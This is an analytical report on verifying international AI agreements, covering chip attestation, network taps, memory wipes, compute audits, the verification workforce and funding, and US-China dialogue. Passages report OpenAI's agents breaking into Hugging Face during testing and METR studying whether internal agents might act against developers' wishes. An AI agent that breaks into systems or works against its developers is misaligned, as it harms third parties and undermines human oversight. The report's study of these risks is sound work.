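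Some AI chips already have such features, and a company can use them to reassure a customer. Between rival states, a signature can be trusted only to the extent that the key is secret and everyone who designed, made and delivered the chip was honest. China would have to trust an American chip designer, for instance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

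*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a separate processor to monitor the AI chip and putting both in a secure enclosure. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Power, memory and bandwidth

Electricity meters and other physical sensors could show how hard the chips were working. A verifier would estimate the total computation from the power use, then subtract the jobs the prover declared. Suppose the meters indicate 100,000 chip-hours of work and the declared jobs account for 90,000. The other 10,000 might come from a secret job or from declared jobs running inefficiently. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, because verifiers cannot yet predict accurately enough how much power a given job should use.

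A sensor might also show what kind of job a chip is running. Cankaya's overview mentions a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used an AI model to classify chips as training a model or running one, based on power, memory and temperature data. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be difficult if a state tried to disguise its work.

Memory wipes would limit what a prover could keep on its machines between checks. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the verifier sends enough random numbers to fill a machine's memory and then asks for them back. A prover that returns them all has no room left for anything else. Amodo wants this to take minutes, but an initial test on one rack of machines took about a day.

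Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about restricting the connections between chips. They suggested groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. Answers to users are mostly text and need little capacity, but chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to it. At ten megabytes a second, a one-terabyte update would take 28 hours to send. The verifier would need to inspect the cables but not any code. New training methods that exchange less data could weaken the restriction.

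### Finding computing that nobody declared

To find hidden computing, verifiers would start with the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can work together on one training run. A complete inventory would have to follow each chip from the factory to its owner and include chips sold before the agreement.

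Future chips could help by reporting their location. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This works only while the chip's key stays secret, since anyone who had the key could reply for the chip from somewhere else.

People could also reveal a violation. A secret project with thousands of chips needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and some of them might talk. Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification. Three are chip features, network taps and physical sensors, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which governments could set up without new technology. Scher and Thiergart thought whistleblowing and interviews were likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness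 is unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. The more cautious view seems right, because nobody can calculate a detection rate for whistleblowers the way Karvonen's team did for compressed models.

### Audited disclosure of computing

Companies could begin with a much simpler measurement, how they divide their computing. In November, Lifland (2026) proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that leading AI companies regularly disclose how much computing they use for AI research and development, for safety research and for serving customers, with third-party auditors checking the figures. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to slow AI development and sees these disclosures as the first step.

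Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on such an audit. If companies agreed to wait before using a new model internally, an auditor would have to know that none of their chips were running it. Enforcing a rule against large training runs would require the same kind of check. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the computing they could see matched the company's report and that the company had no other computing. A cap on research computing would also have the advantage of slowing the discovery of better methods. If companies only delayed training runs, Lifland warns, those discoveries would pile up and cause a sudden jump when training resumed.

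Auditors could check a company's report against its chip purchases, cloud contracts and job records without needing a sealed cluster. Classifying the reported work may be harder than counting it. An experiment on how a model reasons could be safety research or a step towards a more capable model, and a company under a research cap would have a reason to choose the label that keeps it under the cap.

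### How ready the tools are

The ratings below are for use between rival states unless otherwise noted. A tool is an idea if it exists mainly as a design, a demonstration if it has worked in a test, and deployable if governments could start using it now.

| Tool | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps that send only hashes | Idea | No hardware test of a tap that both sides can rely on |
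| Re-running inference | Demonstration | No trial in a sealed cluster that two rivals share |
| Re-running training | Demonstration on small jobs | Repeating full-scale training reliably |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstration | Cost for the largest models |
| On-chip attestation | Deployable between companies and customers, otherwise a demonstration | Trust in the chip and its makers |
| Power and other sensors | Early demonstration | Telling hidden work from inefficient work |
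| Memory wipes | Early demonstration | Speed |
| Bandwidth limits | Idea | Training methods that need less communication |
| Chip counts by inspectors | Deployable | Access, and chips that nobody declares |
| Location reports from chips | Idea | Protecting the secret key |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Deployable | Unknown rate of missed violations |
| Audited disclosure of computing | Idea, though auditors could start with willing companies | Agreed categories and proof that nothing is missing |

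The tools that governments could use soonest depend on people and physical access. Baker and colleagues expect that provers could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Combining layers would help, because three independent methods that each caught half of all violations would together miss one in eight. But methods that depend on the same incomplete list of chips are not independent, because they would all miss the same hidden data centre.

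### No agreed unit

Test-ban negotiators could write a limit of 150 kilotons into a treaty and argue afterwards about how to measure it, but AI negotiators have no equivalent unit. The usual candidate is the total number of operations used to train a model. Governments increasingly use it to decide which models need special rules, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) points out that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. The same number of operations also produces a more capable model as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years an unchanged cap would allow models as capable as those that once needed eight times the cap.

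Another option is to measure the model itself instead of the computing that went into it. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text and notes the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If the probabilities for four tokens are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Cankaya's overview gives 7.04 for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 6.52 for one with 13 billion. Nearly doubling the size reduced perplexity by only 7 percent, so a limit on perplexity would have to depend on small differences like this.

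Predicting text is also only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much better at work such as writing software without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity might therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Perplexity has an advantage for a verifier, because anyone with the model and the text can calculate it. But the two sides would have to agree on the text and keep it from developers, since a model predicts text better if it was trained on it. They would also need to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Even then, perplexity would be a proxy for ability, roughly as seismic magnitude was for yield. Seismologists could eventually calibrate the conversion using explosions of known yield. AI researchers can compare perplexity with scores on tests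 of particular skills, but they disagree about which skills matter.

Verifiers would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggested running the test in protected hardware and comparing the model's code and weights with those of the version the developer had trained or released. This would prevent a developer from submitting a weaker model. However, they cautioned that researchers did not yet know how to test for many of the properties an agreement might cover.

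## How many people work on AI verification, and who pays them?

Most tools for checking what a rival's AI chips are doing are still designs or early demonstrations, and few people are building them. Probably a few dozen people work mainly on verifying AI agreements between states. There is no proper census, so this estimate is based largely on attendance at two workshops in 2026.

### Two workshops

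About 40 people met in Berkeley early in the year to discuss how governments could check future international agreements on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, initiated the meeting. Over two days, the participants mostly agreed that the first things to build were devices added to a data centre from outside and a sealed cluster of computers to check the prover's declarations. They described their field as tiny and short of talent and funding.

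The second workshop, AViD, drew more than 100 researchers and engineers on 17 May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by FAR.AI, the AI safety non-profit that hosted it with the Center for AI Safety. AViD took place alongside a major academic conference on computer security, which made it easy for security researchers to attend. It also covered a wider subject, how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without seeing its secrets. Business customers and ordinary auditors want such evidence too. One speaker came from Flashbots, a company best known for its work on cryptocurrency. The higher attendance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the field more than doubled in a few months.

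The papers and workshops involve some of the same people. Gabriel Kulp, a co-author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, went to the Berkeley workshop and led a discussion at AViD on measuring AI chips' power use. Mauricio Baker, the paper's lead author, presented a proposal at AViD. Adding the two attendance figures would therefore count some people twice, and attendance doesn't show who works on the subject full time. Even if everyone at AViD worked on it full time, the field would be smaller than the chemical weapons inspectorate was in January 1998, nine months after its treaty took effect.

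These are the main groups that took part in the workshops or have published designs:

| Group | What it is | Part in AI verification |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Think tank | Designs and analysis; hiring engineers for prototypes |
| Amodo Design | Engineering firm | Builds and tests hardware; hiring |
| Lucid Computing | Company | Prototypes; hiring |
| TamperSec | Company | Took part in the Berkeley workshop |
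| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Non-profit | Overall design for use between rival states |
| MATS | Research training programme | Network taps and power measurements |
| Birmingham, Harvard, Illinois, MIT and Worcester Polytechnic | Universities | Cryptographic proofs, re-running of AI jobs, provably correct software, tamper detection |
| FAR.AI, Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute | Non-profits | Workshops |

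RAND has been here before. Its physicists worked out in 1958 how a country might muffle a nuclear test.

The field needs an unusual mix of skills. Its organisers want engineers who can program specialised chips, experts in data-centre networks and in sending data by light, cryptographers, and people who enjoy breaking into secure hardware. They also hope to recruit from high-frequency trading firms, whose engineers build equipment that handles data with almost no delay. Outside engineering, they want diplomats, arms control veterans and people who know the Chinese AI industry. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered to pay for workshops partly because hardware security, cryptography, AI safety and government rarely interact.

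### China

Participants in Berkeley thought mainland China had a young but growing AI safety community and essentially no one working on treaty verification. They could not tell whether Chinese AI companies were quiet about serious risks because they saw little danger or because they were cautious in public.

That judgement came from people meeting in California, and they may have missed work that Chinese institutions do not publish. By November 2026 it also needed some qualification, because the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international AI safety, had published the paper on US–China verification by Shih and colleagues, whose 12 authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. They discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. But this is policy work rather than engineering, such as building network taps, and the number of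 Chinese engineers working on such tools is unknown.

This matters more here than in most sciences. If American engineers design every device, Chinese officials will have to rely on foreign experts or train their own before they can judge whether the devices are safe to install.

### The grants

Most of the money clearly meant for AI verification has come from philanthropy. In 2024 donors gave $4.1 million in grants for hardware guarantees, meaning chips or add-on devices that could prove how someone was using them. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, followed with a call for proposals that was open until June 2025. It expected to award between $2 million and $10 million.

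Longview hoped to fund designs and prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, and teams to attack both. It was also considering a grant of $2 million to $10 million to start a research organisation that would spend two to three years building a working version of the most ambitious design, a secure processor enclosed with each AI chip. The grants it eventually made may have differed from those described in the call.

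Only some of this work was for agreements between rivals. One of Longview's priorities was technology for verifying where chips are, partly so that the United States could enforce its export controls. The same technology could help verify a treaty, but China would have good reason to see it as a tool for keeping chips from Chinese users.

The funding advertised at AViD in 2026 was either small or had no stated total. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join an organisation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, promised $10,000 for each winning proposal on AI verification and evaluation, and help finding a team and further funding. Companies also pay for some relevant work. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that would show which model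 produced a given answer, but has not disclosed its budget for this.

The 2024 grants and the 2025 call total $6.1 million to $14.1 million over two years, or roughly $3 million to $7 million a year. The true figure is higher because this total leaves out salaries that RAND or a university pays from general funds. For comparison, the US nuclear agency's grant to the Michigan group of universities for nuclear verification research was alone worth $5 million a year.

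### What governments pay for

Governments spend far more than this on AI safety, but the public programmes are mostly for testing AI models or making them more reliable. None of those described below has the stated purpose of verifying agreements between states.

AI Forge has the most promising pedigree of the American programmes. DARPA, which ran Vela Uniform when it was called ARPA, announced it with the National Science Foundation on 1 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, is a partner. *DARPA And NSF Quietly Stood Up A Joint Forum* (Almeida, 2026), an article for a grant-writing service, lists three research areas: understanding how AI systems reach their decisions, controlling those systems, and making them resistant to attack. A new non-profit would assemble university teams from a list of vetted institutions, and AI companies would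 supply models and computing.

The research on control comes closest to verification, because it aims to produce "strong, verifiable evidence" that a model behaves within set limits. Such evidence would help a government trust a model it was using, but would not show whether a rival was running a forbidden training job. The announcement gave no budget, so the size of AI Forge is still unknown.

A British government plan of 24 October 2026 gives £120 million to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, for testing, research and technical standards (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). Ten days earlier, Nvidia had promised British academic laboratories $250 million worth of computing over five years for research on the safety of AI agents (The News International, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources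 to boost UK AI safety*, 2026). At $50 million a year, Nvidia's pledge is at least seven times the grants identified for AI verification, although researchers cannot use computing time to pay engineers' salaries.

The word "verification" also causes some confusion because it has more than one meaning. ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, began its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Researchers in the programme use "verification" to mean proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. Such proofs could help engineers build a checking device that both sides of an agreement trust, but they wouldn't reveal whether one side has a second, undeclared data centre.

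Australia does not fund AI verification, though two of its government bodies do related work. According to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, one office handles nuclear and chemical verification and researches new techniques with universities. A separate AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, about A$7.5 million a year, but no explicit mandate for verification. The article calls for a research programme that the two bodies would plan together.

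Some of this spending would still be useful under an agreement. If states promised to test powerful models before release, people at the British institute could run the tests. Intelligence and defence agencies may also be funding secret work. Military agencies were the main sponsors of test-ban seismology, so a count of public programmes could miss the most important ones.

### The comparison with Vela Uniform

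Vela Uniform had a budget of $10 million in its first fiscal year, or about $110 million in today's money. The US consumer price index averaged 29.6 in 1960 and is now roughly 330, so a 1960 dollar was worth about 11 of today's dollars. For figures covering the whole decade, the average index of 32 gives a factor of about 10.3.

| Vela Uniform spending | At the time | Factor | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
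| First fiscal year, to June 1960 | $10 million | 11.1 | about $110 million |
| Annual rate in January 1961 | $66 million | 11.1 | about $730 million |
| Average year in the 1960s | about $20 million | 10.3 | about $210 million |
| ARPA money for universities, per year | about $6 million | 10.3 | about $60 million |

In an average year, Vela Uniform spent about 30 to 70 times as much as the identified grants for AI verification. The comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect, because seismologists had to drill deep holes, set off explosions and equip stations around the world, while AI researchers can build a small version of a network tap with parts already on sale.

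The universities' share is probably a fairer comparison, since it mostly paid for research. It was still about nine to 20 times as large as the AI grants. Some of the difference reflects the ages of the two efforts, but Vela Uniform's funding peaked near the start. Its first-year budget, in today's dollars, was nearly eight times the maximum that the 2024 grants and Longview's call could have provided together.

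### Too few auditors

The shortage of people is better documented among third-party auditors. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of large AI developers, but the profession that would do them does not exist, according to Bramwell (2026) in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*.

The Illinois auditors will measure companies against the companies' own promises. Massachusetts lawmakers are already considering a more demanding bill, which would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months to a yearly compliance audit. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that very few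 people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about how a company governs itself.

If a law like the Massachusetts bill applied to five developers, auditors would have to complete 15 risk evaluations and five compliance audits every year. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley and one of the best-known evaluators of AI models, had only 35 staff in the summer of 2026.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and would like to be many times larger, but could not find the people. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, would be happy to see the field grow tenfold.

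METR takes no money from leading AI companies or their employees, in order to protect its independence. It says it is funded by donations, though the companies give it access to models and free computing. Its staff can earn about the same salaries as they would at an AI company, but they get no shares, which may be worth more than the salary.

Some people accept that trade. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). One recruit adds almost 3 percent to a staff of 35, but a move like this also takes a safety researcher away from a company that needs them.

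Auditing can be expensive even for a small team. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, some of them millions of words or word fragments long. The team used AI to read them and spent about $400,000 on AI services, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). That is nearly a tenth of the 2024 grants for hardware guarantees. AI can make up for some of the missing staff, but METR's investigators still had to worry about whether its summaries were true.

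A small field also tends to share its funders. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that calls for evaluators to be independent of AI companies. Many of them belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI and later ran Longview's AI programme. Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic of this network, and shared funders don't prove that anyone has softened a finding. But if a few donors changed their minds, auditors and treaty verifiers could suffer at the same time, much as ARPA's change of priorities hurt seismologists in the 1970s.

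### Whether money or people are scarcer

Auditors and treaty verifiers both need security specialists and engineers who understand how large models run, and AI companies compete hard for the same people. Both also need to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested. AViD's organisers saw this check as a good place to start because it was probably feasible with current methods and companies would want it for their own security.

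Most of the other skills differ. An auditor may spend weeks testing what a model can do or asking how a company makes decisions. Someone building a network tap needs to know about optical cables and specialised chips, and may never have evaluated a model. METR's difficulty in hiring is therefore weak evidence about the supply of hardware engineers. Many of these engineers work for chip makers, telecoms companies and trading firms, and have probably never heard of AI verification.

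Auditors may not hire many people from the existing AI safety profession. In an online discussion, someone involved in METR's hiring said that only two or three of its employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Both could be right, because the critic was counting people who had done occasional projects or had been looking for projects to do.

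A lack of people seems to limit auditors more than a lack of money does, at least at METR. A less famous organisation might find it harder to raise money.

Hardware verification is short of both people and money. The $4.1 million granted in 2024 would pay eight people for one year at the top salary METR offers, with nothing left for equipment. If each engineer cost $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would support about 13 of them for three years. That is a small team for a device that has to withstand a hostile government's best hackers, so funding would limit the work as soon as someone assembled a capable group.

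But the funders also seem to have trouble finding such groups. Longview told applicants that they did not need a finished plan, offered to introduce them to possible collaborators, and looked for people to found the research organisation it had in mind. Coefficient Giving's incubator tried to fill the same gap. Funders would have less need to do this if many strong teams were already applying. The scarcest people may be those able to lead an engineering project and willing to leave a secure job for a field with no guaranteed customer.

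More grants of the same kind would help only partly, because a two-year grant gives people little reason to give up a career. Chris Painter, METR's president, expects more people from AI companies to join once clear rules create steady demand for auditors. Treaty verifiers can't yet expect similar demand, because no government has signed an agreement that would require their work.

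## Does AI verification have test sites, access and a forum that rivals trust?

With more money, AI verifiers could hire engineers, but the engineers would still need a place to test their devices, permission to look inside AI companies, and experts from rival countries willing to examine the results together. Academics would need work they could publish.

### Test sites and ground truth

Nuclear, chemical and test-ban verifiers could all try out their methods on known cases. An AI test site would be a cluster of chips where one team hides violations, such as a training run disguised as ordinary user requests, and another team tries to find them.

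There is probably no shared cluster of this kind yet. Karvonen's team had to make its own test cases, for example by compressing a model and checking whether its method detected the change. FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) lists among the topics for the May meeting which benchmarks, data sets and mock attacks researchers need to judge verification methods. FAR.AI probably would not have asked this if the field already had an accepted standard. But this evidence is indirect, and a company or an intelligence service could have a secret test site.

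Governments have done more to test AI models. In July the US standards agency, NIST, unveiled a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This resembles a proficiency test if developers have not seen the data. But it measures what a model can do, and a verifier needs to know how often a network tap or a re-run would catch a false declaration.

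A test site could answer that question with a modest number of cases, using the same arithmetic as random checks. If a method catches all 30 violations that testers plant, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 10 percent of such violations. If they plant 300 and it catches them all, that limit falls to about 1 percent. Testers could probably run 300 small computing jobs in a few weeks, whereas Vela Uniform took eight years to set off seven nuclear explosions.

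The calculation assumes that a real cheat would use the same tricks as the testers. Testing three hundred versions of one trick would provide little evidence about a different trick, so the testers would have to include inventive attackers, preferably from both sides of the agreement.

Publishing those attackers' methods could help a cheat. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) responds to a similar objection about tests of AI models. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023, wants the government to publish some of its tests and keep others classified. Taylor points out that people trust the algorithms that protect government systems because cryptographers publish them. The chemical weapons inspectorate publishes its rules and grades but keeps its samples secret. Daley suggests something similar for AI agreements. The two sides would agree in advance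 which kinds of cheating to test, and a panel that both trusted would publish its conclusions but protect the most sensitive methods.

### Access

Chemical inspectors can enter a plant because its government has accepted a legal duty to let them in, whereas METR and other outside evaluators usually get access at an AI company's invitation, and the company can limit what they publish.

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on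 well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

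Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't fully check the result. This matters because the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Full disclosure might not have settled the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

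An earlier METR exercise had fewer problems with redaction. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That exercise examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The later exercise examined how fast a company was improving its models, which its competitors would want to know. Verifiers of a limit on AI development would need the same information, so they should expect companies to be just as reluctant to disclose it.

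METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic even with restricted access. It read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic again had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

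Partial access can also lead to greater access, at least when political leaders want it to. Soviet officials had American instruments in Kazakhstan switched off during nuclear tests, but only a year later the American and Soviet governments measured nuclear explosions together.

Verifiers also need employees who can talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

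The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that communications about the firings have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

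Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. Either way, the dispute is a problem for verification, because interviews and whistleblowing are among the few methods governments could use now, and both work badly if employees don't know what they may tell an outsider. An agreement could include rules on what employees may disclose and protection for those who follow them.

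Government testers have had trouble getting access too. Taylor, a former insider, writes that the American team assembled in 2023 lacked the money and access to work inside the leading companies, and that this gap has not closed. This is one person's view, and the article asks Congress to pay for such teams.

### A forum for experts

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI but have not announced a technical group like the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which governments set up to work on test-ban monitoring.

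The talks came out of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced them as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, a difference that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) presents as telling. In September both governments confirmed a dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), covers an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. It does not mention verification. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

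On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could become a basis for verification, because governments that test models in the same way can compare results, but exchanging methods doesn't show that either government is using them.

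The incident channel is similarly limited because each government would report on its own country's AI systems, so one that wanted to hide an incident could say nothing. The governments also haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise would be extremely hard to verify, since a missile looks the same from outside whether an officer or a computer chose its target.

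Having the same officials handle AI and trade may also be a problem. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed both in September, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The GSE kept working through years when governments were not negotiating a test ban. A quarrel over chips could more easily stop an AI dialogue run by trade negotiators.

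The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed bringing in more specialists. Its paper *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* describes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity experts. One of these subgroups could eventually do for AI what the GSE did for seismology, if both governments gave it real data and a problem to solve.

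Outside government, the Safe AI Forum's paper of 24 November is the closest thing to shared technical groundwork. Shih and colleagues examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss three ways of checking them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on this paper and also on Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Some of the same people are thus beginning to work on the subject over time, as the seismologists in Geneva did. But a research paper commits no government to anything, whereas the GSE's members exchanged measurements on their governments' behalf. Shih and colleagues recognise that workable arrangements will need more research, testing, and contact with public authorities and companies.

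All this evidence comes from public statements and papers, so it could miss confidential work between the two governments. Daley also cautions against copying the GSE too closely, because it took two decades and could rely on arms-control institutions that already existed. Daley recommends short rounds of tests that each country could begin separately or researchers could run unofficially.

### Publishable results

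The test-ban seismographs gave academics a reason to take part, because anyone could use the records to study the Earth. AI verification also offers academics something to publish. Zero-knowledge proofs and tamper-resistant hardware are established research subjects, so a doctoral student can write papers about them even if governments never sign an AI agreement. FAR.AI's workshop had speakers from Cornell Tech, Waterloo, MIT and other universities.

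The data will be harder to share than seismic data because network taps record trade secrets and private messages. Companies could not release those records as the seismologists did theirs, so the useful by-products are more likely to be methods and devices. Even the workshop was closed and off the record. Its list of speakers shows that some academics are interested, but it is weak evidence about whether universities will hire or promote people for this work.

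### Where the comparison fails

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation of why arms control is rare. In Daley's summary, a state must see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when states cannot monitor from outside and inspectors must enter places where people do both permitted and forbidden work.

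AI data centres fit this description. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the owner has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing in an emergency and which sites do military work. Monitoring a test site with a seismograph thousands of kilometres away revealed far less.

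Daley goes further and argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size. China fears spying, so it provides only totals for each data centre. A large run could be hidden in those figures, so American analysts use AI to combine the totals with satellite images and records of power use. This helps them detect violations, but it also lets them work out the schedule of Chinese research. China responds by providing less data. In Washington, opponents of the agreement point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more intrusive inspections, which makes China still more afraid of spying.

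Nobody has observed this cycle in AI, because no such agreement exists yet. Test-ban history supports parts of the argument, since Soviet fears of spying limited inspections and opponents of a ban cited the theory of muffled explosions. But better seismology generally reduced the need for inspections, so better monitoring does not have to produce this cycle.

The outcome for AI will depend on whether engineers can separate proof of compliance from other secrets. Daley calls this property filterability and cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley considers it still conjecture whether filterability could withstand a hostile state. The risk of leaks seems greatest for methods that give the verifier more raw data. A sealed cluster that reports only whether a job passed would expose much less, although a long series of results could still reveal a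 pattern. Harack and colleagues also count the conflict between transparency and security among the main challenges, but think AI verification may be workable.

AI verification differs from test-ban verification in timing, as well as in lacking a stable unit like the kiloton. Seismologists could report an explosion after it happened and still help a government respond, because a test does not give a country a finished arsenal. But a trained AI model may be ready to use, and its owner can copy it. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model gives other states information but no warning. AI verifiers therefore have to work during training.

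A government also knows whether it has set off a nuclear bomb, but an AI developer may not know everything its systems have done. Taylor reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in five days before OpenAI connected the incident to OpenAI's own testing. A company could therefore make a false declaration by mistake. Verifiers would have to allow for such errors without giving dishonest companies an easy excuse.

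The two sides may also have less reason to want an agreement. Some nuclear treaties depended partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other's weapons. Daley acknowledges that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first with a powerful AI system has little reason to give its rival early warning.

### AI's advantages

AI verifiers also have some advantages over the early seismologists. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses particularly on AI development that relies on thousands of chips. Work on that scale needs large buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. Seismologists had to be ready for an explosion almost anywhere under a large country, and they usually had nothing to measure until it happened. This advantage will shrink if developers learn to spread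 training over many small sites.

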